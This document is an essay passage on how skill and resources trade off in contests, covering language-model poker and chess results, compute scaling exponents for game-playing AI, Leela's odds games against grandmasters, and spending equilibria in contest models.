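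*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared leading language models from February 2026 at several games. In chess, 40 games per pair were enough to spread the models over more than 1,300 Elo points. In poker, each pair played 20,000 hands, for 900,000 in all, with every deal played twice and the seats swapped. The best model, GPT-5.2, won between 57% and 76% of its matches against each rival. After about 180,000 hands apiece, the plausible ranges for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 still overlapped. The ranking also depended on how winning was measured. Grok 4 came third in chips won but had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents, because it won a great many chips from a few weak ones.

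### The paradox of skill

As players improve and their abilities converge, luck decides more of the results. This is known as the paradox of skill. Results vary because of both differences in skill and luck, so if the differences in skill shrink and the luck stays the same, luck accounts for a larger share of the variation. Lambrecht's data provide weak evidence of this. In hyper turbo tournaments, the standard deviation of ratings was 5.4 points at $3.50 tables and 4.8 at $60 tables, perhaps because mostly experienced players choose the higher stakes.

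In Provost and colleagues' tests against GTO Wizard AI, the language model GPT-4 lost 136 big blinds per 100 hands, and GPT-5.3, less than three years newer, lost 16. In *PokerSkill*, Li, Wang and Huang (2026) reduced the loss to 5.7 by giving GPT-5.5 a library of advice written by expert players. A smaller gap in skill takes many more hands to show reliably in the results. If the luck per hand stayed at 16 big blinds, GTO Wizard AI would need about 370 hands to have a 95% chance of finishing ahead of GPT-4, 27,000 against GPT-5.3 and 210,000 against GPT-5.5 with the library.

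The paradox applies only to competitors of similar skill, and a newcomer may be much better than all of them. A contest that seems to be decided mostly by luck among experts may depend much less on luck for such a player. In poker, results among the best human players made it seem that only very small edges were possible, but Libratus then beat professionals by about three times the margin by which strong professionals usually win.

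### Contests that happen once

In September 2026 the poker players Wiktor Malinowski and Ossi Ketola each put up $1 million for a match. A single pot of $1.81 million ended it within minutes (Grant, 2026, *"Limitless" Sucks Out to Win Triton $2M Heads-Up Match in Minutes*). A difference in skill between two professionals could not show in so few hands. They agreed to a rematch for twice the money, but two matches would reveal little more about their relative skill than one.

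A contest is effectively played once if the loser can't play again. A referendum, a coup or a race for one patent is close to this, and luck can decide it permanently. Companies that launch many products and lawyers who argue many cases get enough separate trials for a small edge to show in their overall results. Wars are in between, because they contain many battles but the loser of one usually enters the next with fewer troops.

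Repetition favours the stronger side when the prize goes to whoever wins most of the rounds, but sometimes one success is enough. An intruder trying to break into a computer network can fail repeatedly and still win if failures do the intruder little harm. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, 22 attempts give the intruder a 90% chance of getting in, even though the defender has a 90% chance of stopping each one.

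## Training compute and win rates between game-playing AI agents

Researchers can measure decisiveness fairly directly with game-playing programs, because they can control how much compute (the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs) each program gets and make programs play each other thousands of times. In several games, a program's Elo rating rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, so each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points.

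That straight line is the ratio form on a different scale. If every tenfold increase in compute C adds s points, then

Elo = s × log10(C) + a constant.

Bradley-Terry strength is proportional to 10^(Elo/400), and so to C^(s/400). Substituting this into the Bradley-Terry formula gives

p1 = C1^m / (C1^m + C2^m), with m = s/400.

The decisiveness equals the Elo gain from a tenfold increase in compute, divided by 400. Neumann and Gros made this connection, and said that researchers had sometimes missed power laws in their own results because they reported those results as Elo ratings.

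Compute differs from soldiers in that developers use it mostly before the match, to make a single player better. The comparison between skill and numbers therefore becomes one between better training methods and more compute.

### Hex, Connect Four and Pentago

Jones (2021) made the first careful measurement in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, using Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 models on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 with AlphaZero, a method in which a neural network learns by playing against itself and uses tree search to look ahead. Jones then played about 700 million matches between 2,800 snapshots of the models saved during training. Between random and perfect play, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo points on every board size, which is a decisiveness of 1.25.

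Jones summarised the result as a rule that an agent with twice its opponent's compute wins about two thirds of the time. The formula gives 70% at a decisiveness of 1.25 and exactly two thirds at a decisiveness of 1. The highest-draw model also predicts two thirds. Jones noticed the resemblance but was willing to call it a coincidence until someone had tested other games.

In 2022, Neumann and Gros trained AlphaZero agents on Connect Four and on Pentago, where players try to line up five pieces and rotate a quarter of the board after every move. They repeated each training run six times and rated 1,326 Connect Four agents and 714 Pentago agents. Compute was less decisive in both games. The best agents at each level of compute followed a line with a decisiveness of 0.55 in both, or 220 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute.

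They measured the effect of network size separately, by training every network until compute no longer limited its performance. The exponents for size were 0.88 in Connect Four and 0.87 in Pentago. Dividing 0.55 by 0.88 gives about 0.62, the exponent for how the best network size grows with compute. With ten times the compute, the best network is therefore about four times larger, and the rest of the increase goes to longer training.

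Neumann and Gros calculated an exponent of about 1.3 from Jones's Hex data and could not explain why it was more than twice their own. The two studies used different games, and Jones made larger networks both deeper and wider, while Neumann and Gros kept the depth fixed.

### More recent estimates

Later measurements put the exponent for training compute closer to 0.55. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) studied two single-player video games, Starpilot and Craftax. The agents never played each other, so the researchers simulated contests by running every agent through the same 1,024 game levels and awarding each level to the agent with the higher score. Ten times the training compute added 241 Elo points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax, which gives exponents of 0.60 and 0.56.

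They also used the line to forecast larger runs. At ten times the compute of the runs they had fitted, the forecasts were within 45 points of the best agents' ratings. At a hundred times, both agents were rated about 80 points below the forecasts. The shortfall in Craftax was more serious than that figure suggests, because with the settings derived from their fitted laws, the last tenfold increase in compute added only 123 points instead of the predicted 224.

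A program can also use compute during play by searching more positions before each move. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a small chess network trained in two and a half days on eight graphics cards. It played at roughly 2,400 Elo with 64 searches per move and at 3,251 with 100,000. If those ratings are on the same scale, each tenfold increase in search added about 270 points, an exponent of 0.67. In Jones's 9 × 9 Hex, ten times the training compute could replace about fifteen times the search, which would make a tenfold increase in search worth roughly 425 points.

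For Go, *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) relies on an older study by Neil Thompson and others (2022), which found the same straight-line relation in the history of chess and Go programs.

For language-model agents, the Elo gain from each tenfold increase in compute can shrink as the budget grows. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) gave four agents, including Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Opus 4.8, up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) on each of 14 open-ended problems, such as packing shapes or speeding up a program. The better solution won each comparison. Their baseline was an agent that starts afresh on every attempt and keeps its best result. This is the highest-draw model again, so the baseline gains exactly 400 Elo points per tenfold compute, a decisiveness of 1. Several of the four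 agents gained faster than that at first, because they could learn from their earlier attempts, but by the largest budgets all four were gaining less than 400 points per tenfold compute in the pooled results.

Leading contestants in seven long programming competitions instead gained more Elo from each successive doubling of time. Time isn't the same as compute, though, and nobody has measured a comparable exponent for people.

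For direct play between language models, the available measure of resources is price. In *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026) rated 39 models on ten games, from chess and poker to bargaining, using 147,015 matches on the Game Arena platform. The strongest model, Gemini 4 Carbon, was rated 424 and cost about 28 cents per turn after an adjustment for differences between games. GPT-6 Luna was rated 78 and cost 0.13 cents. No cheaper model was stronger than either. Between these two models, each tenfold increase in price added about 149 points, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.37. Carbon costs more than 200 times as much as Luna, but its expected score against Luna is only about 88%. Prices include profit margins, and the models come from different companies with different methods, so the exponent is a rough estimate of how strength rises with price and is weak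 evidence about the effect of compute alone.

*LimiX-2* (2026) gives a newer estimate for model size, from models that make predictions from tables of data rather than play games. On the TabArena benchmark, doubling the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) added 46 Elo points, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.38. In four comparisons on other benchmarks, the gain was between 17 and 35 points.

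The table converts these slopes into expected scores. The last column gives the multiple of the resource that cancels an opponent's 100-point advantage.

| Contest and resource | Decisiveness | Score with twice as much | Score with ten times as much | Multiple that cancels 100 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hex, training compute | 1.25 | 70% | 95% | 1.6 |
| Best of independent attempts | 1.00 | 67% | 91% | 1.8 |
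| Connect Four, network size | 0.88 | 65% | 88% | 1.9 |
| Chess, search during play | 0.67 | 61% | 82% | 2.4 |
| Starpilot, training compute | 0.60 | 60% | 80% | 2.6 |
| Craftax, training compute | 0.56 | 60% | 78% | 2.8 |
| Connect Four and Pentago, training compute | 0.55 | 59% | 78% | 2.8 |
| Language models, price per turn | 0.37 | 56% | 70% | 4.7 |

### What a better method is worth in compute

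If one developer's method produces agents 100 Elo points stronger than a rival's at equal compute, its agents would score 64% against the rival's. The rival can cancel this advantage by using 1.6 times the compute in Hex, or 2.8 times in Connect Four. These are break-even ratios of the form a^(1/m), with a = 1.78, where skill multiplies strength after the exponent is applied. The rival needs a larger ratio in games where compute is less decisive.

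A developer with a third of its rival's compute is like the 100 units facing 300 in the earlier example. If both developers used equally good methods, the smaller one's agents would score 35% in Connect Four, where decisiveness is 0.55, and 20% in Hex, where it is 1.25. If the smaller developer's method got 10% more out of every operation, those scores would rise to about 36% and 22%. To score 50%, it would need a method worth 105 Elo points in Connect Four or 239 in Hex.

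Liu and colleagues found a gain of that size by changing only how an agent divided its budget on a single packing puzzle. At about 38 million tokens, the agent's Elo gain per tenfold increase in compute dropped below 400, and starting again became a better use of tokens than continuing. They therefore split 100 million tokens among three separate sessions and kept the best answer, which rated 264 points above one long session. At the rate of independent attempts, that improvement would take 4.6 times the tokens. The answer also rated 355 points above ten short sessions, each of which stopped while the agent was still learning quickly.

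### Where the straight line ends

More compute cannot improve an agent that already plays perfectly. On Hex boards up to 9 × 9, Jones's best agents matched MoHex, a program that plays perfectly at those sizes, and their ratings then stopped rising. In Connect Four, the scaling trend no longer held once networks came within about 10 Elo points of a perfect solver. If two developers both have more compute than perfect play requires, a tenfold difference in compute gives neither an advantage, whatever scaling exponent the smaller agents followed.

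Performance is also flat at the low end, where an agent has too little compute to beat random moves. In Hex, each extra row and column multiplied the compute needed for any improvement by four and the compute needed for perfect play by seven, so additional compute helps over a wider range on larger boards. In chess and full-sized Go, where nobody knows perfect play, the upper limit could be a long way off.

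Sometimes more resources make an agent worse. Neumann and Gros (2024) found in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* that ratings in checkers and in Oware, a game of sowing and capturing seeds, rose with network size up to a point and then fell. Oware agents trained with other settings rated higher, so the agents had not reached perfect play. In both games, many different lines of play lead to the same few endings, so these endings appear unusually often in the training data. The largest networks became better at evaluating these endings but worse at evaluating opening positions, which matter more.

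In the same paper, Neumann and Gros found that the exponent for network size changed when they changed how much randomness the Connect Four agents used in choosing moves, which is a problem for treating the exponent as a property of a game. Some of the change came before the randomness had made the agents' choices any worse.

Draws cause a different difficulty, because an expected score of 76% might mean 76 wins and 24 losses in 100 games, or 52 wins and 48 draws. Both give the same Elo lead, about 200 points, but the weaker player never wins in the second case. This matters if a draw is as good as a win for one side, such as a defender who only has to hold out. Some versions of the Bradley-Terry formula have a separate term for draws, but Plomecka and colleagues count a draw as half a win, like most Elo systems. In checkers, perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, so as programs get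 closer to perfect play, the better program's lead should produce fewer wins.

### Whether one rating per player is enough

The derivation at the start of this section assumed that the Bradley-Terry formula is correct, which requires odds to multiply. If A beats B at odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, A must beat C at 6 to 1. A consistent ranking would only require A to be the favorite against C.

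A transitive game, meaning one without cycles, can still fail this requirement. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022) showed this in *On the Limitations of Elo* with a family of three-player examples. Suppose player 1 wins 55% of games against each of the others, while player 2 wins 95% against player 3. Player 1 is the best because it is favored against both opponents. But if every pair plays equally often, player 2 wins more games in total, and Elo ranks it first.

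Their remedy gives each player two numbers, u and v, and sets the natural logarithm of the odds that i beats j to

u_i v_j − v_i u_j.

If every v is positive, this can be rewritten as v_i v_j (u_i/v_i − u_j/v_j). The ratio u/v then ranks the players, and the product of the two v's determines how much a given gap in the ranking counts. In effect each pair has its own decisiveness. Ordinary Elo is the case where every v equals 1. For other values of u and v the players form a cycle. Bertrand and colleagues proved that any table of win rates is a combination of such pieces, at most one of them transitive, and reported better predictions than Elo's on data that included chess and StarCraft II. (They also describe a method that Czarnecki and others proposed in 2020, which uses game theory to sort players into levels of strength but does not predict win rates.)

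In *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) tested the formula on eight sets of records, including chess, Go, StarCraft, tennis and people's votes between language models. In their main test, they estimated ratings from some of the games, then checked whether those ratings improved a Bradley-Terry fit to the remaining games. If the formula is right, the ratings should add nothing to the fit. The test rejected the formula in all eight cases. With 185,000 chess players and 426,000 Go players, however, the test would detect even a small error in the formula, as well as changes in players' skill over time.

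Elo and similar systems still predicted results better than more flexible systems in six of the eight sets of records, including those for chess, Go and StarCraft. The flexible systems estimate several numbers for each player, and most players in those records had played too few games for that. The formula is wrong in detail but often accurate enough to forecast results when players face opponents like those they have faced before.

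Predicting win rates from ratings is less safe when the opponents change. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity*, proved that when a game is not transitive, a player's rating depends on whom it plays. Badanin (2026), in *CHSM8*, encountered this problem when he rated chess programs by their results against Stockfish, an engine he had set to a rating of 2000. One of his own networks was rated 1890, below ChessLFM with search (2001) and Otter (2021). Those ratings predict that it would score about 34% against ChessLFM and 32% against Otter, but it won the two matches with 57.5% and 56.1%.

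Stockfish at that setting mostly plays strong moves but makes deliberate mistakes, and skill at exploiting those mistakes doesn't necessarily help against other opponents. When Badanin fitted one set of ratings to all 64,746 games among 20 players, his network moved ahead of both rivals, at 2006 against 1969 and 1972. Otter scored slightly better than even against Stockfish, Stockfish beat Badanin's network, and the network beat Otter, so the three may also form a true cycle. But Otter's lead over Stockfish is small enough to be due to chance.

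Among language models, a single rating can hide large differences between games. In an early release of Plomecka and colleagues' ratings, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were within four points of each other overall. Opus 5 won their matches in all the board games except chess, while Sol won at bargaining and at poker, the latter by 118 to 82. Their results were roughly even on average across the ten games, as the ratings predicted, but not in most individual games.

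An exponent from these studies is therefore most reliable for contests between agents of the same type in the same game, and much less reliable for predicting how an AI system would do against an unfamiliar kind of opponent. The training compute may have improved skills that matter little against that opponent.

### A lead over an opponent that does not improve

Suppose two agents start evenly matched, with a decisiveness of 0.55, and only one adds compute. That agent wins 78% of games after a tenfold increase, 93% after a hundredfold increase, 98% after a thousandfold increase and 99.4% after a ten-thousandfold increase. Each tenfold increase multiplies its Bradley-Terry strength by 3.5 but adds less to its win rate than the one before, because the win rate is approaching 100%.

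Fogelson and colleagues generalise this in an analysis of whether developers with small budgets will catch up with the leading AI companies. They compare two developers whose effective compute grows exponentially, one faster than the other. They call a measure of performance "meek" if the gap between the two developers on it eventually closes, and "mighty" if it persists. Every measure with an upper limit is meek, including the win rate against a fixed opponent. Bradley-Terry strength is mighty as long as the game has no ceiling. Their example is chess, where any cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion. A far larger computer can run a stronger program, but this gives its owner almost no further advantage against a human.

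The two measures can diverge. In this example, two developers start level with a fixed opponent, with m = 0.55. The leader's compute grows tenfold each year and the follower's grows threefold.

| Year | Leader against fixed opponent | Follower against fixed opponent | Leader against follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 65% | 66% |
| 2 | 93% | 77% | 79% |
| 3 | 98% | 86% | 88% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95% | 96% |

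The leader's advantage against the fixed opponent peaks at about 16 percentage points in the second year and then shrinks, while its advantage in direct play against the follower keeps growing. The follower will therefore soon be able to get past a defence that nobody upgrades about as well as the leader can, but the leader will keep its advantage if the two compete for a single contract. Fogelson and colleagues call rewards like the contract positional, and note that such rewards fall outside their classification because they depend on both developers' abilities at once.

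Even against a fixed opponent, the last few percentage points of win rate can matter a lot when losing does serious harm. After a thousandfold increase in compute, the growing side wins 97.8% of games, which gives it about an 11% chance of winning 100 independent games in a row. Another tenfold increase adds less than two points to its win rate but raises its chance of winning all 100 games to 53%. So performance can seem to level off if people count wins, even though losses are still falling substantially.

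A win rate is also a poor measure of skill when the opponent is far too strong. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) reports a 13 × 13 Hex experiment in which a program that combined search with human-readable rules played against the same rules without search. The program with search won 11.5% of games with 100 simulated continuations per move, 59% with 800 and 100% with 1,600. The rise from 11.5% to 59% alone is a gain of more than 400 Elo points. Yet the same program lost every game against KataHex, a specialist Hex program, at all three settings.

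## Handicap games: how much starting material a skill advantage is worth

In a handicap game the stronger player starts with fewer resources, so the handicap that brings the score to 50% measures what that player's skill is worth. Chess players call these handicaps odds. A player who gives knight odds starts without one knight, and one who gives queen odds starts without the queen.

Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) gives rough values for pieces in the starting position of 3 for a knight, 3.5 for a bishop, 4 for a rook and 8 for a queen, with the pawn in front of the king's bishop as 1. The textbook values of 3 for a knight, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen suit endgames. If every pawn counts as 1, each side starts with 37 points, excluding the king. A player giving knight odds therefore has 34 points against 37, and a player giving queen odds has 29 against 37.

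### Chess programs against grandmasters

For years, programs that could beat anyone at ordinary chess could not beat a grandmaster when they started without a knight. The program Komodo beat Maxime Vachier-Lagrave at two-pawn odds in 2018, but in 2020 it lost five games out of six to David Smerdon at knight odds, according to the encyclopedia article *Ways to improve winning chances against a stronger player*. Marcogio9 (2024) reports in *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* that a later version, Komodo Dragon, won 3 games, drew 8 and lost 10 in three such matches.

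The scores changed when developers trained networks specially for odds play, using Leela Chess Zero (Leela), an open-source program based on AlphaZero's method. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports that in March 2024 an ordinary Leela network scored 25% against David Navara at knight odds, in games of 3 minutes plus 2 seconds per move. In December an odds-trained network scored 80% at the same speed against Awonder Liang, whose rating was almost identical. That is a gain of about 430 Elo points, though it is based on only 16 games.

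The table gives results for the odds-trained networks. Leela itself usually moves within a second or two, whatever the human's time limit.

| Opponent | Odds | Human's time | Games | Leela's wins, draws, losses | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aleksandr Lenderman, 2024 | Knight | 15 min + 10 s | 18 | 14, 2, 2 | 83% |
| Joel Benjamin, January 2025 | Knight | 60 min + 30 s | 8 | 1, 5, 2 | 44% |
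| Hikaru Nakamura, May 2025 | Knight | 3 min + 2 s | 16 | 13, 2, 1 | 88% |
| Hikaru Nakamura, mid-2025 | Rook | 3 min + 2 s | 14 | 7, 5, 2 | 68% |
| Players in the world top 50, 2025 | Rook | mostly 3 min + 2 s | 59 | 39, 11, 9 | 75% |
| 17 players in Jerusalem, November 2025 | Rook | 90 min + 30 s | 31 | 18, 8, 5 | 71% |
| Players rated over 3000 at one-minute chess on the site Lichess, to January 2025 | Queen | 1 min | 446 | 338, 50, 58 | 81% |

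Nakamura, one of the best fast players in the world, did better than his peers. According to *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (Kaufman, 2025), other members of the world top 50 had scored 4% in 80 games at knight odds, without a win. Larry Kaufman is a grandmaster who hosts and tunes the odds-playing versions of Leela.

In March 2026, Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to beat Leela over 30 fast games in which it gave up its queen in return for a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games, played at 3 minutes a game, so Kaufman allowed an extra second per move. Masters and grandmasters then played more than 400 games at the slower limit. Only Jeffery Xiong, who is rated over 2700 in fast chess, came out ahead, by 20 to 14, after a losing record on his first day.

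### Why an engine should not assume a perfect opponent

A chess program normally picks the move that does best against the best reply. This works when the position is level, but a program without its queen is losing after every move, so the rule gives it no good way to choose. Suppose one move loses slowly against any sensible reply, and another loses quickly against a single reply that is hard to find but wins against everything else. A program that assumes perfect play picks the first, but the second would win 60% of games against someone who finds the right reply 40% of the time.

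*Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* explains this with rock-paper-scissors. Choosing each option a third of the time is safe against everyone, but it gains nothing from an opponent who plays rock too often.

More searching can make an ordinary program worse at odds chess. Kaufman (2025), in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, explained that a deep search rates every move as losing and picks the one that would last longest against another engine. The developers had limited Leela to about 20,000 positions per move at knight odds, roughly a second's search, and to 800 at queen odds. When a forum member complained that Benjamin's match was knight odds plus time odds of 100 to 1, Kaufman replied that more time would have hurt Leela.

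Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, found a way round this limit. Leela's usual search goes through a tree of moves and replies and gives more and more of its effort to the opponent's best replies. In Joshi's version, once the search has visited one of the opponent's positions a set number of times, it stops adjusting. It then samples the replies there in the proportions reached so far, so plausible mistakes keep their share while Leela's own moves still get a deeper search. Joshi tested both versions at queen odds against a fixed opponent:

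| Positions searched per move | Ordinary search | Joshi's search |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

Between the best setting of each, the gain is about 370 Elo points. Against people online, the new search added about 150.

The special training has a similar purpose. The developers trained the network on knight-odds games between Leela and an engine that imitates strong human play, so it learned which of its losing positions such a player often fails to win. A given material deficit also matters less when more pieces are on the board. Leela avoids even exchanges because, as Kaufman (2025) put it in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, it is better to be behind by 9 to 8 than by 5 to 4. An even exchange leaves the difference the same but worsens the ratio for the side that is behind, so within a game the ratio form describes material better than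 the difference form.

Evidence from ordinary chess suggests that positions of equal theoretical value are not equally hard to play. *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal (2026)* examined 26.4 million human games for positions that the engine Stockfish rates as level. In some of these positions, one side consistently scored better than the players' ratings predicted, and the other side spent longer thinking.

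### The value of a piece depends on who is playing

Between equally strong computer programs, an extra pawn yields a score of about 68%, equivalent to 130 Elo points, according to H. G. Muller in the forum thread *piece value*. A knight is worth much more, but its value depends on the players' strength. A grandmaster quoted in another thread, *Chess*, put it at about 1,000 points when the weaker player is near international master level, roughly 2400. When he gave his own students a knight, he broke even against those rated about 1800, some 600 points below him. An extra knight is worth less to weaker players because they make enough mistakes to give it back several times in a game.

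*Knight value* reports a test with Komodo's weaker skill settings in which a knight was worth only 190 to 460 points, with the highest value at the strongest setting. Kaufman thought these figures were far too low and said his own tests put a knight at 900 to 1,000 points when the player receiving it is rated around 2500. The tester was unsure how accurately the settings matched their nominal ratings, which could explain part of the disagreement.

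The value of a piece also depends on the time limit. Fabiano Caruana, then second in the world, lost to Leela by 8.5 to 0.5 at knight odds in games of 3 minutes plus 2 seconds. Benjamin, rated 2473, had just beaten it with an hour per game, according to the thread on his match. (Kaufman had raised the search limit to 30,000 positions after Benjamin's first three games, so Caruana faced a slightly different program.) *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess*, an early post by the developers, says that extra time helps the weaker player much more than it helps the side giving odds. So for anyone who can win at knight odds in a long game, some shorter time limit should make the match fair.

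Later in the Nakamura thread, Kaufman estimated that tripling a player's time adds roughly 200 Elo points, which corresponds to a decisiveness of 1.05 for thinking time. Leela's performance rating at rook odds was 2909 in fast games and 2321 in the long games in Jerusalem, where the humans had about 24 times as long. This drop of about 600 points gives a similar decisiveness of 1.09, which is probably too high because most of the Jerusalem players were young and likely to be better than their ratings. The usual estimate of 500 points for the same change of speed gives 0.9.

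We can use these numbers to compare extra time with extra material. Nakamura's score at knight odds put him 338 points behind Leela, so at Kaufman's rate he would need more than six times as long per game to score evenly against it. Kaufman suggested 10 minutes plus 5 seconds, about three times as long, partly because he thought Nakamura had resigned some games too early.

In *Queen for Knight challenge* (2026), the programmer Christopher Whittington objected to fast games as a measure because simple oversights decide too many of them. Kaufman replied that a strong grandmaster with 3 minutes plays about as well as a 2200-rated player with 30 minutes. If he is right, the fast results are still informative, but they reflect Leela's play against a much weaker opponent than the grandmaster's title suggests.

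### Does each extra handicap cost the same?

In the difference form, each extra point of material should be worth a fixed number of Elo points. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that, in long games, Leela is an even match for a player rated about 2600 at knight odds and about 2400 at rook odds. Its estimate for two knights is closer to 2000 but is based on only five games. If two knights count as 6 points, each point is worth 200 Elo. Nakamura's two matches give a similar figure. His deficit fell from 338 Elo at knight odds to 130 at rook odds, a difference of about 208 for one point of material. However, he also had the first move in eight of the rook games, and Leela had faster hardware. The agreement is also partly circular, because the project used results like these to set the piece values.

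A constant Elo value per point of material does not fit the whole range of handicaps. If a knight is worth 950 Elo points, or over 300 per point of material, the difference form predicts that queen odds should be worth about 2,500. The ratio form, fitted to the same knight, predicts about 2,700. The real value seems to be nearer 1,800. Leela's break-even opponent in fast chess was rated about 3250 at knight odds, if the top-50 players who scored 4% at those odds had an average rating of about 2700, like those who played at rook odds. At queen odds, the break-even opponent is close to international master level, some 850 points lower, and adding that to the knight's 950 gives 1,800.

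Both formulas treat the value of material as fixed, but a larger handicap is fair only against a weaker opponent, for whom each piece is worth less. Training also affects the comparison between handicaps, because Leela played the queen-for-knight games with a network made for rook odds, although it has one made for queen odds. Its break-even opponent in those games was rated about 2580 in fast chess, not much weaker than the grandmasters it faced and only modestly above the break-even level for full queen odds.

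Elo fits these games imperfectly. In Jerusalem, Leela's performance rating was 2321 overall but 2417 against titled players. The program often allows an early draw by repetition when the opening has gone badly, and weaker players accept the draw while stronger ones play on for a win.

Against a perfect player, no amount of skill could make up for a missing knight, because the extra knight is enough to force a win. Leela depends on its opponent's mistakes, and it needs more of them as the handicap grows. In Jerusalem, no one beat it at rook odds with an accuracy below 97% on Lichess's measure, and some players lost with 90 to 92%. At queen odds in early 2025, one minute per game was too little for even the best humans to come out ahead, but they could with two minutes, or with one minute plus an extra second per move. In a long game, the estimate of 2600 for knight odds implies that a knight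 is already too much to give the world's best players.

Go players use handicaps more routinely. The weaker player places extra stones on the board before the first move, and each step in amateur rank is meant to equal one stone. In January 2018 the program FineArt gave two stones to Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, and won. Lee Sedol played two games with a two-stone handicap against the program HanDol in December 2019 and won one of them. Two stones therefore looked close to a fair handicap between the best professionals and the programs of that time, though this estimate rests on only three games.

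### What the handicaps imply outside chess

A master who is a knight ahead normally expects another master to resign, so Leela's results are strong evidence that a large gap in skill can overcome a serious disadvantage in resources. But knight odds gives the opponent only 1.09 times Leela's material, and queen odds 1.28 times, far below side B's 3 to 1 advantage over side A. Leela is also much more than 10% better than its opponents.

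The break-even ratio is so small because material is extremely decisive in chess. If a 9% advantage in material offsets 950 Elo points, the ratio form needs a decisiveness of about 65, compared with about 1 for thinking time. In a contest with a decisiveness of 1, the same 950 points would offset an advantage of 237 to 1. Chess could therefore greatly understate how many opponents a skilled side can take on in other contests. Chess players also can't use their skill to recruit more pieces or persuade the opponent's pieces to change sides, which is how Cortés closed most of his gap in numbers.

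In other ways chess unusually favours the more skilled side. The rules are fully known and games take almost no computing to simulate, so developers could train Leela on as many lopsided games as they needed, against imitations of the people it would face. By December 2025 its odds-playing versions had also played over a million games online, and Kaufman could adjust the settings after a bad result. An army or a company that expects to be outnumbered seldom gets to practise that way. Without such practice, Komodo failed to beat Smerdon when it started without a knight, despite being much stronger at ordinary chess.

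## How much each side chooses to commit

In a handicap game, the players agree on the material before the first move. The examples so far have likewise fixed A's force at 100 units and B's at 300. Outside games, each side usually decides how much to commit, and its decision depends on what it expects the other side to do. B's greater resources then help only if B thinks the prize justifies using them.

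### Equal spending in the ratio form

Suppose both sides value the prize at V, every unit costs 1 whether its owner wins or loses, and side 1's units are a times as effective. With a decisiveness of 1, side 1 chooses C1 to maximise

V × aC1 / (aC1 + C2) − C1.

It stops adding units when the last one raises its expected winnings by exactly what it costs. The conditions for the two sides are

V × aC2 / (aC1 + C2)^2 = 1 and V × aC1 / (aC1 + C2)^2 = 1.

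The left-hand sides are equal only if C1 = C2. Substituting this back in, we find that each side spends aV / (1 + a)^2 and that side 1 wins with probability a / (1 + a). This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side could do better by changing only its own spending.

When one side has a 10% edge in skill, each side spends 24.9% of the prize's value and the more skilled side wins 52.4% of the time. Each side's expected profit is the prize's value times the square of its chance of winning, so the more skilled side's expected profit is 21% larger than its opponent's.

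This result implies that B loses most of its advantage over A when the prize is small. The table gives the prize in the same units as the forces.

| Value of the prize | A commits | B commits | A's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 25 | 52% |
| 400 | 100 | 100 | 52% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 222 | 33% |
| 1,600 or more | 100 | 300 | 27% |

B's extra 200 units start to matter only when the prize is worth about 400, because that is when A runs out of units. A's chance is 27% when the prize is so valuable that both sides commit everything. But B's wealth would matter at every prize if it made B's units cheaper. If B paid a third of A's price per unit, it would buy three times as many units, and A's chance would again be 27%, even if neither side had a budget limit.

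*Payoff Shares in Two-Player Contests* (Häfner and Nöldeke, 2016) solves the version in which skill multiplies strength after the exponent m is applied. Both sides still spend the same amount, m times as much as before, and the more skilled side still wins with probability a / (1 + a). Higher decisiveness increases the waste without changing the odds. This holds only while m is at most 1 divided by the favourite's chance of winning, a limit of 1.91 for a 10% edge. Above that limit, the weaker side would lose money on average and would rather spend nothing. But the stronger side would then cut its spending to almost nothing, which would tempt the weaker side back in, so no fixed pair of amounts is stable.

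### Peace and submission

Neither peace nor one-sided submission can be an equilibrium of the ratio form, which Hirshleifer considered a crucial flaw. If both sides spend nothing and share the prize, either can take all of it by spending any amount, however small. If only one side spends, it already has the whole prize and gains by spending less, until its spending is so low that its opponent can profit by spending again.

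In Hirshleifer's difference form, the first unit of spending brings only a limited gain. When k = 0.04 and both sides value the prize at 100, even the most productive unit only recovers its cost, so both sides can spend nothing and keep 50 each. Hirshleifer then raised side 1's valuation to 400. Side 1 now spends 65.8 and takes 93% of the prize. Side 2 keeps the other 7% and spends nothing, because its first unit would recover only a quarter of its cost.

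With the same valuations, the ratio form with m = 1 predicts that side 1 spends 64, side 2 spends 16, and side 1 wins 80% of the time. Side 2's expected profit is 4, less than the 6.7 it gets by submitting in the difference form. Side 1, the stronger side, also does better when side 2 submits, with a profit of 307 instead of 256.

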